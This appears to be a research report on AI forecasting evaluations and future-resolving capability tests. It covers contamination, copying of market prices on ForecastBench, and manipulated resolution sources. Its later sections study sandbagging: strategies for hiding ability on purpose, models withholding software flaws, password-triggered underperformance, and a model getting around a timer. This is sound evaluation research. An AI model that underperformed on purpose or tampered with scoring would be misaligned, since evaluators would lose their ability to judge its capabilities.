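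Li and colleagues also checked whether the later questions were just harder. On the same questions from the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions that were new to both. But DeepSeek may have benefited from more recent background knowledge as well as from remembered outcomes. The instruction failed, since it should have suppressed both, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

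The published cutoff is unreliable. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, when Biden had met Xi that year, and it reported no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a lucky guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. A clearer case is Anthropic's Claude app, whose standing instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 although the model's cutoff was November 2024. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters, cites evidence that the effective cutoff also differs from topic to topic. The effective cutoff can also be earlier than the published one. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve documents in OLMo-2's training data stopped in November 2022, a year before the model's stated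 cutoff.

### Why small leaks matter and are hard to measure

Even a faint memory of an outcome can improve a score a great deal. Suppose a model's honest forecast for an event is 40%, and the event happens. Its Brier score is $(0.4-1)^2 = 0.36$. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. The model has gained three quarters of what it would have gained by knowing the outcome for certain. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* gives the general rule. If $b_0$ is the honest Brier score and the leak moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome, the score improves by

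$$b_0\,w(2-w).$$

A precaution that reduces $w$ from 1 to 0.5 therefore removes only a quarter of the inflation. A leak also produces the largest improvement where the forecast without it would have been worst, so leaks help most on the surprising events that would best distinguish a good forecaster from a poor one.

The paper tests this with two copies of one model. Both trained on news-style documents about the same past events, but only one copy's documents included the outcomes. One document about an event improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The score did not improve for events without documents. On the hardest questions, the rule predicted more inflation than there was.

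The paper shows that evaluators can't detect leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff, as they often try to do. It applied a similar check to five leading models, comparing earlier and later questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs. Four did significantly better on the earlier questions, which would normally suggest leakage. This is probably because models know more about the world near their cutoff, and their knowledge then goes out of date. The paper proves that scores alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from remembered outcomes, however many questions there are.

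Evaluators therefore need another check, such as comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes, or looking for a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff. The paper found such a drop for GPT-5.5, a difference of 0.078 in Brier score. It found no significant leakage in five models that the simple check would have flagged, but the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1, which is as large as many differences between models.

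Backtests can still be useful for developing a forecasting system, where speed matters more than certainty. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that researchers list the leaks their design does not prevent. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, that list may be long enough that a developer could use it to dismiss an alarming result. With a future-resolving task, most of those leaks would not need to be listed.

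### Each task works only once

Once a task resolves, its answer can become ordinary training data. For example, a question about the 2026 US midterm elections was future-resolving in October 2026, but its answer may be in the training data of a model trained in 2027.

Backtests also lose usable questions as newer models arrive. Li and colleagues point out that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, and so the fewest past events left to ask about. To compare several models on the same questions, evaluators need events later than the latest cutoff among them. OracleProto describes a benchmark that replaces its questions as cutoffs advance. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) applies the same idea outside forecasting, building a new private test from each six-month period of research papers.

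Removing the old questions from the training data wouldn't prevent contamination, because news articles in the data also contain the answers, and one outcome can reveal another. For example, Paleka and colleagues note that a model that learns who won an election can work out who won the primaries.

Progress is awkward to track if a 2026 model and a 2027 model answer different questions, because one set may be easier and evaluators have to adjust for that. They can instead give the new questions to both models, if the developer still offers the old one. But the old model's knowledge of the world will be a year more out of date, so it may do worse even if it reasons just as well. Letting both models search the web would reduce this disadvantage, and is safe as long as the answers don't exist yet.

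Some tasks keep part of their value after they resolve. If a laboratory runs an experiment and doesn't publish the result, the task then has a secret answer, and evaluators can reuse it until the answer gets out. They can't do this with elections or inflation figures, because those results are public.

Using each question once also limits overfitting through repeated submissions. A developer can submit many versions of a model to a private test and keep the one that scores best, which gradually fits the model to the test even if nobody sees the answers. *CapBencher*, a method for publishing tests without giving away the full answer key, identifies this as a weakness of private tests. A future-resolving task gives the developer no feedback until it is too late to retry the question, although the developer may still learn how to do better on the next round.

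### Other defences against contamination

Keeping a test private is the most common defence. Angulo and colleagues mainly argue that this prevents only direct contamination. The model's training data may still include the source material, the outcomes of the events or questions that follow the same pattern. A capable model may also obtain the answers during the test if they are stored where it can reach them.

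*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a way to publish a test on a dangerous subject without publishing the answers, which might help someone build a weapon. Experts write the questions and publish them with a hash of each correct answer. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether the two match. This differs from a hash commitment to a forecast, where the hash hides the model's response. The method works only for answers that have one exact wording, such as the standard name of a chemical, and that are hard to guess, which rules out yes-or-no questions. *Hashmarks* concludes that the method strikes "an imperfect balance" between checking knowledge and preventing people from acquiring it. Hiding the answer key also doesn't remove copies of the answer elsewhere, such as in a textbook that the model was trained on.

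Another approach is to generate new questions for every test. In BeyondBench, a program generates puzzles for 44 kinds of task, including Sudoku and sorting lists of numbers, and checks the solutions. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that each kind has more than $10^{15}$ possible puzzles, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the exact one it gets. They claim only that this protects against memorising particular puzzles. Angulo and colleagues list generating new questions as a remedy for distributional contamination too. This seems right only if the new questions depart from the familiar pattern, because a developer with access to the generator could otherwise train a model on millions of its puzzles.

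Evaluators can also use newly published text. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected 7,000 samples of new fiction, news, research papers and computer code in July 2026 and measured how well 80 models could predict each text piece by piece. Better predictions allow a text to be compressed further, so evaluators can score models without questions or an answer key. Gemma 4 31B, one of the best models, compressed the samples to an average of 6% of their original size. But Tan and colleagues note that recent publication doesn't guarantee that a text is uncontaminated, and new text may repeat old text. Much of a model's score also comes from predicting familiar patterns. Gemma compressed C++ code to about 3% of its original size, but English fiction only to about 9%.

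CapBencher detects contamination rather than preventing it. Its questions have several equally correct answers, and the published key contains only one of them, chosen at random. If each question has two correct answers, a model that knows the subject but hasn't seen the key should match it about half the time. A score of 70% over several hundred questions would be strong evidence that the model had seen the key. But this method wouldn't detect a model that had learned the correct answers from the source material, because that material doesn't show which ones the evaluators picked.

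The following comparison applies Angulo and colleagues' definitions to these defences. The conclusion that private tests prevent only direct contamination is theirs, and the others are this report's inferences.

| Defence | Direct | Derivative | Temporal | Distributional | Acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-resolving task | Prevents | Mostly prevents | Prevents | No protection | Prevents |
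| Private test | Prevents while secret | No protection | No protection | No protection | Only if the model can't reach the answers |
| Hashed answers | Hides the answer key | No protection | No protection | No protection | Hides the answer key |
| Generated puzzles | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Only if they break the pattern | Mostly prevents |
| Newly published text | Mostly prevents | Partly prevents | Mostly prevents | No protection | Prevents if the model can't search |
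| Randomised answer key | Detects | No protection | No protection | No protection | Detects use of the key |

Generated puzzles do about as well as future-resolving tasks in this comparison. They are stronger against derivative contamination and slightly weaker against acquired contamination, and they give results immediately. However, they need a program that can both write the question and check the answer. A program can do this for Sudoku, but it can't calculate whether a new laboratory protocol will work. Someone has to run the experiment to find out, and a model that answers beforehand can't have seen the result.

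## High scores without the capability

Even when nobody could have leaked the answers, a model can score well without much of the ability the test is meant to measure. The best-documented example is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs to measure how well AI systems predict events. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sees "no risk of training contamination" in it. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, FRI's October 2025 report on the results by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, calls forecasting "hard to game" but also describes a leading model that did well by copying.

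### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, FRI publishes 500 questions about the future. Half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people forecast events or bet on them. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from fixed templates. They cover regularly updated figures in public databases, such as share prices, inflation expectations and counts of protests. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its 30-day average over the previous year.

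*Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) explains that FRI chooses the questions ten days before forecasts are due, publishes them at midnight on the due date and accepts answers until the end of that day. Teams may use any method based on language models, including web search and extra training. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *ForecastBench* and set many questions partly so that people couldn't answer them all by hand in a day.

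Forecasters get the latest value of the figure with each dataset question. With each market question in the main "Tournament" ranking, they get the market's own forecast from ten days earlier. On a betting site, this forecast is a price. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens sells for 36 cents, the implied probability of the event is about 36%. In a separate "Baseline" ranking, models get no prices or tools.

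Because systems that enter at different times answer different questions, FRI adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date from the system's squared error. Suppose the price is 70%, a system forecasts 80% and the event happens. The market's error is $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ and the system's is $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$, so the system's adjusted score is $-0.05$. A negative score means the system did better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI uses a statistical model to estimate every question's difficulty and every forecaster's skill together.

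FRI then averages the adjusted scores, adds back a constant $C$ (for market questions, the market's own average Brier score) and converts the result to a "Brier Index":

$$\text{index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted score}+C}\right)$$

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced this scale in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (March 2026). Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% every time scores 50.

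In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had become the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and that its superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024.

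### Copying the market price

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 scored best on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price, and for 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Markets are usually accurate, so staying close to their prices produced good scores but gave little evidence of whether the model could forecast.

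The original design rewarded copying even more directly. Until a market question resolved, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the crowd's forecast from the previous day. If the crowd stayed at 30%, a model that copied it got a perfect score of 0, while a model that forecast 10% got 0.04, even if it had good reasons to disagree. If a system left a market question blank, the team filled in the crowd's forecast to avoid giving an advantage to anyone who collected prices from the sites.

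How much a system adds to the price is a better measure of its ability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on an online forum, calculates "the score for adding nothing", meaning the score of a forecaster who submits the price in the prompt unchanged. In August 2026 the market's average Brier score, using prices on the due date, was 0.0769. The prices in the prompts were ten days older and less accurate, by 0.0076 on the questions for which both prices are available. A copier would therefore have scored

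$$100\left(1-\sqrt{0.0769+0.0076}\right) \approx 70.9.$$

Dominus compares this with the scores of real forecasters:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Market price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| FRI's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| FRI's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |

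The last two rows come from runs in which FRI gave models the same questions with and without the price. Without it, the models did little better than if they had answered 50% every time. Seeing the price raised their scores by about 16 points. They would have scored higher still by submitting it unchanged, so their adjustments made the forecasts worse on balance. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than a forecaster that copies the price.

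Dominus also compared 527 entries individually with the market price, each on at least 50 resolved market questions. With so many tests, some entries will look better or worse than the market by chance, so Dominus applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

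The test uses FRI's adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the market price on the due date. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the earlier price the forecasters were shown in their prompts. Because the two prices can differ, some of the 442 may have done no worse than the earlier price, and an entry could have improved on it without proving better than the due-date price.

The analysis can't show which systems copied. One of the top 30 entries had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price, but half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where any competent forecaster will be close to the market. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, and some may have looked up a live price. Human forecasters had the price too, and one superforecaster wrote that 36% seemed "about right". The score for copying the market price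 on the due date fell from 76.3 in April to 72.3 in August because the questions had become harder, so it is a useful benchmark only for scores from the same day.

The obvious fix is to withhold the market price, as FRI does in its Baseline ranking. The best models' Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year in that ranking, compared with 0.015 in the Tournament ranking, so the copying had hidden some real progress. But a model that can search the web can find the price itself. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US interest rate decisions about as well as the market. Its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in such examples, though this one rests on the system's own explanation.

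Evaluators could block the search, but they would then give up the safe web access that future-resolving tasks allow. They could instead let every system see the market price and report how much each one improves on it, as Paleka and colleagues recommend. This reveals when a system has added nothing, but it doesn't change the ranking of systems that answered the same questions, because it subtracts the same amount from every score. A system that copies the price will still rank above an independent forecaster that is slightly less accurate than the market.

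### Learning the question templates

Most dataset questions have no market price to copy, but anyone can study the templates. Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) that developers now know the question types and the databases, and can "teach to the test". The superforecasters saw the questions for the first time in 2024 and had to answer many of them quickly.

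The question about riots in the Philippines shows what a developer might learn. Riots tend to come in bursts, and a few violent months raise the yearly average, so most months probably fall below it. A system that had learned this pattern could answer "probably not" for any country, without any information about it, and be right more often than wrong.

Karger and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of specialisation by drawing equal numbers of questions from each source and spreading them across subjects. This deals with one complaint from Paleka and colleagues, who point out that about half of the questions available to FRI came from a single database of armed conflict and unrest. Their other complaint, that the dataset questions follow only a few templates, remains unaddressed.

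The results fit the suspicion but don't confirm it. By July 2026, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions. On market questions, only Cassi's system and one anonymous submission did. But the Forecasting Research Institute's more innocent explanation is that language models are good at looking up data and working out how often things usually happen. Good Judgment agrees that they should do well on dataset questions.

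New templates would help to test whether a system has learned the old ones. FRI announced that it would update the dataset questions in autumn 2026 and add quantile questions, which call for a range of values instead of a yes-or-no probability. In the first round with new questions, evaluators could include some old ones of similar difficulty. If a system does much better on the old ones, it has probably learned their templates. The comparison works best in the first round because developers can learn the new templates afterwards.

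Taking more questions from prediction markets is a less reliable fix, because people there also ask about regularly published figures. Good Judgment calls these "dataset questions in market clothing", and one of its examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

### Many entries and big bets

A developer can also improve its chances of topping a ranking by entering more systems. Suppose a test has 20 yes-or-no questions, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. A system that guesses has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If 100 systems guess independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will score that high. Anyone who sees only the top score is likely to think that the winning system can forecast.

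ForecastBench has hundreds of entries, and some teams submit several. In July 2026, three systems from one company, Torchcast, held the top places on the preliminary leaderboard. A team with three entries has three chances to benefit from luck, so its best score will tend to overstate how good the system is. Holding all the top places doesn't itself suggest luck, though, since similar systems should get similar scores.

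Luck matters more when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election. Suppose that parties A and B are equally likely to win, and that a test has 100 questions about what will happen afterwards. Each event has an 80% chance of happening if A wins and a 20% chance if B wins. An honest forecaster says 50% for every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler assumes that A will win and says 80% throughout. The gambler's expected score is

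$$\text{if A wins: } 0.8(0.8-1)^2 + 0.2(0.8-0)^2 = 0.16$$

$$\text{if B wins: } 0.2(0.8-1)^2 + 0.8(0.8-0)^2 = 0.52$$

The gambler's average is 0.34, clearly worse than the honest forecaster's, but the gambler will probably beat the honest forecaster if party A wins. A developer with two entries can do better by basing one on a win for A and the other on a win for B. One of them will score about 0.16 and almost certainly beat the honest forecaster, although neither contains any information about who will win the election.

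Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted to gambling like this, choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They don't know whether language models do the same, and doubt that current models are consistent enough to do it. But even if no system gambles on purpose, when many systems lean in different directions, the one that leaned the right way that year is likely to come first.

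The Brier Index makes such gambles slightly more attractive. In a correction to their article, Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledge that on a single question the index rewards forecasts of 0 or 100% over honest ones. They show that the problem almost disappears with ten independent questions. But 100 questions that all depend on one election can behave much like a single question. ForecastBench covers enough subjects that the effect there should be small, but it could be serious in a test about one country or one disease.

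Contest organisers deal with the first part of this by limiting entries. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allowed each user only one prize-eligible bot. Metaculus' general competition rules disqualify anyone who enters more than once, including through a second account.

Evaluators can discourage gambling by testing over several periods, as Paleka and colleagues suggest, provided that a different event matters in each. A gambler with an even chance of being right about each event has only a one in eight chance of being right in all three periods of a three-period test. A developer would need eight entries to be sure that one of them guesses right every time. Repeated tests and limits on entries therefore work better together than separately.

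### Acting on the outcome or the source

A forecaster who can change the outcome, or the source used to settle the question, can score well without predicting anything. Prediction markets offer several recent examples, all involving people with money at stake.

On 15 April 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded a sudden rise that no other weather station in the area picked up. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that someone had bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass about 18°C that day, and made a $21,398 profit. People on online forums suspected that the sensor had been heated with a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) says the French weather service examined the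 sensor and then complained to the police about tampering. Police were still investigating in late April, so tampering remains a suspicion.

In November 2025, Polymarket used the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a false Russian advance just as the bet was resolving, and that the advance then vanished. People had put $1.3 million into the market, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The institute called the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and removed a researcher's name from its website. It didn't say in its statement about the edit whether betting was involved.

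Bettors have also pressured the people who write the reports. In March 2026 the journalist Emanuel Fabian reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem, which affected a Polymarket bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian writes that bettors threatened to kill him unless he changed the story. One message quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie".

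The people in these cases all targeted the evidence rather than the weather in Paris, the front line or the missile's path. Evidence is usually easier to change than the event itself, but some events are easy to change too. Paleka and colleagues note that Manifold has many personal questions, such as "Will I go to the gym today?", which the person asking can settle either way.

A model that submits one forecast and then stops running can do none of this, but an agent might if it keeps running until the question resolves and can send emails, spend money or break into computers. OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation incident was more about how the tests were scored than about stolen answers.

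The best repair is to ask about outcomes that the system cannot affect and settle the questions from sources it cannot reach. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi, another prediction market, now verifies some of its weather bets with data from The Weather Company, but using an outside source is not enough, since the French weather service and the Institute for the Study of War were outside sources too. After the incident in Paris, Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, which someone could presumably heat in the same way.

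Taking the median of several weather stations would be safer, because a cheat would have to tamper with most of them. Waiting also helps. The false advance in Ukraine had disappeared from the map by the next morning, so checking the map again two days later would have prevented the payout. Evaluators can also publish a hash commitment to their choice of source and keep the source secret from the model until the question resolves.

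### Tasks that people check by running or measuring something

Some kinds of gaming are harder and others are easier when evaluators run an attack on a newly found software flaw or measure how well a newly designed molecule works.

Copying is still possible whenever the evaluators supply something useful. Dominus points out that many tests give an AI agent tools and hints without reporting what a system could score just by using them. If the prompt for a software task includes a report of where the program crashes, much of the work may already be done. The equivalent of the copier's score would be the number of flaws an ordinary automated tool finds with the same report. In a biology task, it would be the score of the best design in the prompt, resubmitted unchanged.

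If a model's attack works on real software, it matters little whether the model learned a template. The same success on practice programs written for a test would be weaker evidence of capability, because the model may have learned the habits of the people who write them.

A working attack is still real if it took many attempts, since a criminal can also try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. Evaluators should still report the number of attempts, because it shows how much time and money an attacker would need. Laboratory measurements are different because they vary by chance. If a team measures 100 designs once each, the best result will probably be partly luck. Measuring that design again and reporting only the second result removes this bias. Betting on one scenario is rarely a problem in either case, because the model produces something that works or doesn't, instead of a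 set of probabilities.

Tampering with the scoring is the greater danger for tasks that a computer checks. No model could have raised the air temperature in Paris, but a program that checks an attack or times a calculation may run on a machine that the model can alter. Claude Mythos Preview got around a timer in a similar way. Evaluators can fix this by rerunning the finished attack or program on a clean machine that the model has never had access to, using their own timer. Laboratory measurements are safer as long as people run the instruments, but less so if the model controls them.

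## Low scores despite the capability

A model can easily hide an ability on an ordinary test. If it can answer all 100 questions on a multiple-choice test, it can score exactly 40 by deliberately getting 60 wrong. A future-resolving task seems to rule this out, because a model that can't identify the right answer can't deliberately pick a wrong one. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research similarly argues in *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* that underperforming is harder for a model that can't tell which actions would succeed, because it may succeed by accident.

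But a model can forecast badly without knowing any outcome. Suppose it believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$ instead. Its Brier score will be $(q-1)^2$ if the event happens and $q^2$ if it doesn't, so its expected score is

$$p(q-1)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right is the expected score of an honest forecast, and the second is the amount added by reporting a different probability. If the model's actual estimate is 90%, reporting 90% gives an expected score of 0.09, reporting 70% gives 0.13, and reporting 50% gives 0.25. This holds as long as the model is well calibrated, meaning that events it estimates as 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

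A model could use this to imitate a weaker one. In the forecasting test by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score was 0.015 better than GPT-5's. A forecaster as good as Gemini 3 Pro could expect GPT-5's score if it moved every forecast about 12 percentage points away from its actual estimate, since $\sqrt{0.015} \approx 0.12$. It couldn't hit a target score exactly, as it could on the multiple-choice test, because luck would affect the result. But luck affects honest forecasters' scores too, so missing the target wouldn't reveal the imitation.

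If a model reports 70% whenever it believes 90%, evaluators will eventually notice that its 70% forecasts come true 90% of the time, and can correct for it. A cleverer model would withhold information instead. Suppose it considers nine events 90% likely and a tenth 10% likely, and reports 82% for all ten. Over many such groups, about 82% of the events will happen, so the forecasts look calibrated. But its expected Brier score, where higher is worse, rises from 0.09 to 0.148, and no correction can recover the missing information. Checks for logical consistency wouldn't catch this either, because a poorly informed forecaster can still be consistent.

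Holding back is even easier when the task is to find something. A model searching for zero-days can withhold the ones it finds, and a model designing molecules can submit its fifth-best design. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to withhold the software flaws that a weaker overseer would probably miss.

### What a pass and a failure show

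Future resolution therefore strengthens one conclusion much more than the other. Suppose evaluators think a model is as likely as not to have a dangerous ability. A capable model that tries its best passes the test 90% of the time. A model without the ability passes an ordinary test 30% of the time, because it has seen some of the answers, but passes a future-resolving one only 1% of the time, by luck. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two results differ:

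| Test | Chance of the ability after a pass | Chance of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, and capable models always try | 75% | 13% |
| Future-resolving, and capable models always try | 99% | 9% |
| Ordinary, and half of capable models hold back | 60% | 44% |
| Future-resolving, and half of capable models hold back | 98% | 36% |

A pass on the future-resolving test is close to conclusive evidence of the ability even if many models hold back, provided the pass mark is high enough to exclude copying and lucky guesses. But if half of capable models hold back, a failure leaves a 36% chance that the model has the ability, only slightly below the 44% for an ordinary test. A developer can reasonably add safeguards because of a pass, but it shouldn't remove them because of a failure unless it has separate evidence that the model tried.

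### Whether live tasks look like tests

A model has little reason to hold back unless it suspects that a high score will have consequences. Whether it holds back therefore depends largely on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

In *Propensities Please* (2026), Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues told the model Kimi K2.6 to pursue a hidden goal. It never underperformed on ordinary data-analysis questions. When they added a note saying that the questions were a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that a high score would count as a sign of danger, it underperformed on 43% of the questions. In about half of its attempts, it doubted the note, and in those it mostly answered honestly. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that made the note more believable, it underperformed on 96% of the questions.

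This suggests that future-resolving tasks have an advantage because they can look like ordinary work. Any customer might ask a model to check the current version of a program or forecast next month's grain prices. If the model searches the web, it will find that the program and the prices are real. Evaluators who want an honest effort should avoid labelling such a request as a test of dangerous capabilities.

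The advantage disappears if the format is familiar. ForecastBench's fixed templates are easy to recognise, and so is a prompt that asks for a probability and supplies a market price. Models are also getting better at spotting tests. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* notes that Anthropic had already reported that Claude Opus 4.6 spots tests and tends to adjust its behaviour. In another of Haroen and colleagues' experiments, Kimi played a sales assistant and recognised the scenario as a test in every attempt. When a memo claimed that nobody was monitoring the conversation, Kimi often found the claim too convenient. Haroen and colleagues also cite evidence that models can talk more about being tested as training makes them more capable.

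A model that recognises a test may not exploit it. Before giving any model a hidden goal, Haroen and colleagues placed 13 openly available models in obvious tests where misbehaving would let the model avoid a threat such as being shut down. None reliably behaved well just because someone was watching. Most either refused to misbehave out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging the test. But the scenarios tested whether models would misbehave, not whether they would hide an ability, and didn't include the leading closed models.

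### A check that arrives too late

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives one reason for optimism about sandbagging, in an argument that Redwood Research recommends alongside its own. If a model can do a task and evaluators can check whether it has done it, they can probably train the model to do the task even if it would otherwise sandbag. The model already has the knowledge, and training strengthens whatever produced each success. Carlsmith was unsure whether this would always work, but if it did, evaluators could conclude that a model that still failed such a task after training was unable to do it.

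The main difficulty is that evaluators can't reward a success that never happens. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that learned of a flaw in Linux by reading the Linux source code during training. Evaluators reward the model for breaking into a Linux machine, but it saves the flaw for later. If it never uses the flaw, no amount of this training will reveal it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that specially trained models could resist training by reward in this way, but training on correct demonstrations quickly restored their performance.

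Demonstrations work because the model doesn't have to succeed first. According to Redwood Research, they raise a model's performance to the level of the demonstrations, or as close to it as the model can get. To avoid this, a model should hold back only on tasks that the evaluators can't do themselves. Carlsmith points out that it may not be able to identify those tasks, so holding back is risky.

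Future-resolving tasks weaken this argument considerably. Training by reward needs many scored attempts, and nobody can score a forecast about December until December. Nobody can demonstrate the solution to an unsolved problem either, and the model can easily work that out. Software flaws are a partial exception, because an attack can be scored immediately by running it, but nobody can demonstrate how to find an unknown flaw.

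Evaluators could instead train the model on tasks that have already resolved and then give it new ones. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* gives some support for this approach, reporting that demonstrations followed by training with rewards can reliably restore a model's performance in mathematics, science and programming, even when the supervisor is too weak to check the work fully. But according to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, this depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use. If it can tell the difference, it may do well in training and hold back afterwards.

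A model that remembers how an event turned out can easily tell a past question from one that is still open. Evaluators should therefore train it only on events that happened after its training data ended, and use the same prompts and tools as in the test. Even this might not be enough for the tasks that matter most. The Decoder notes that the models in the study were artificial sandbaggers working on short tasks. A model working on long research or programming projects would have many more ways to fail without being noticed.

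### The auditing games

The UK AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests. Two models deliberately underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and the other three performed as well as they could. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

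The red team trained the first sandbagger, Cedar, to imitate a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks. The second, Oak, held back only on hacking exercises. Its password was a two-space indentation in the list of available tools. It did well with that indentation and badly with the normal four spaces. The red team also gave three of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching between languages, to confuse the blue team. One of the honest models was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked as though it should have been more capable.

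In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 demonstrations per test. It then classified two of the five correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

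Reading the models' responses didn't expose Cedar, whose mistakes looked like those of the weaker model it was imitating. It also led to false accusations, as when an AI agent read an honest model's responses and thought its accuracy of 49.9% was suspiciously close to half. Changing the prompts was no more reliable. The blue team tried prompts ranging from worked examples to Bible verses, and some unrelated prompts raised honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'.

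Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

The best method was to train a model on a single correct demonstration of a test. This exposed Cedar. The researchers found after the game that it would also have worked on Oak, but the blue team had run out of time to try it on the hacking exercises. The training also raised some honest models' scores by about 10 percentage points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The size of the improvement could also mislead. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Demonstrations of other tests helped with Cedar, but not with Oak.

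Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers train models on demonstrations of the test before relying on the results. They caution that this training might work less well on real sandbaggers than it did on their artificial ones. Their tests also had clear correct answers, and both artificial sandbaggers came from the same original model.

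With future-resolving tasks, evaluators have to wait for the demonstrations. They could train the model on one month's resolved tasks and test it on the next month's. This is fairly easy for software, where a published account of how someone found a flaw can serve as a demonstration. It is harder for forecasting, because an outcome doesn't show how to forecast well. A forecast of 70% may have been excellent even if the event didn't happen. Evaluators would need the reasoning of people with good forecasting records, on questions very similar to those in the test, given what happened with Oak.

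### Telling deliberate failure from incompetence

Once answers arrive, evaluators can also check the scores for suspicious patterns. The simplest check comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions will do about as well as chance, so, as *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains, anyone who does significantly worse must know some of the answers and be avoiding them.

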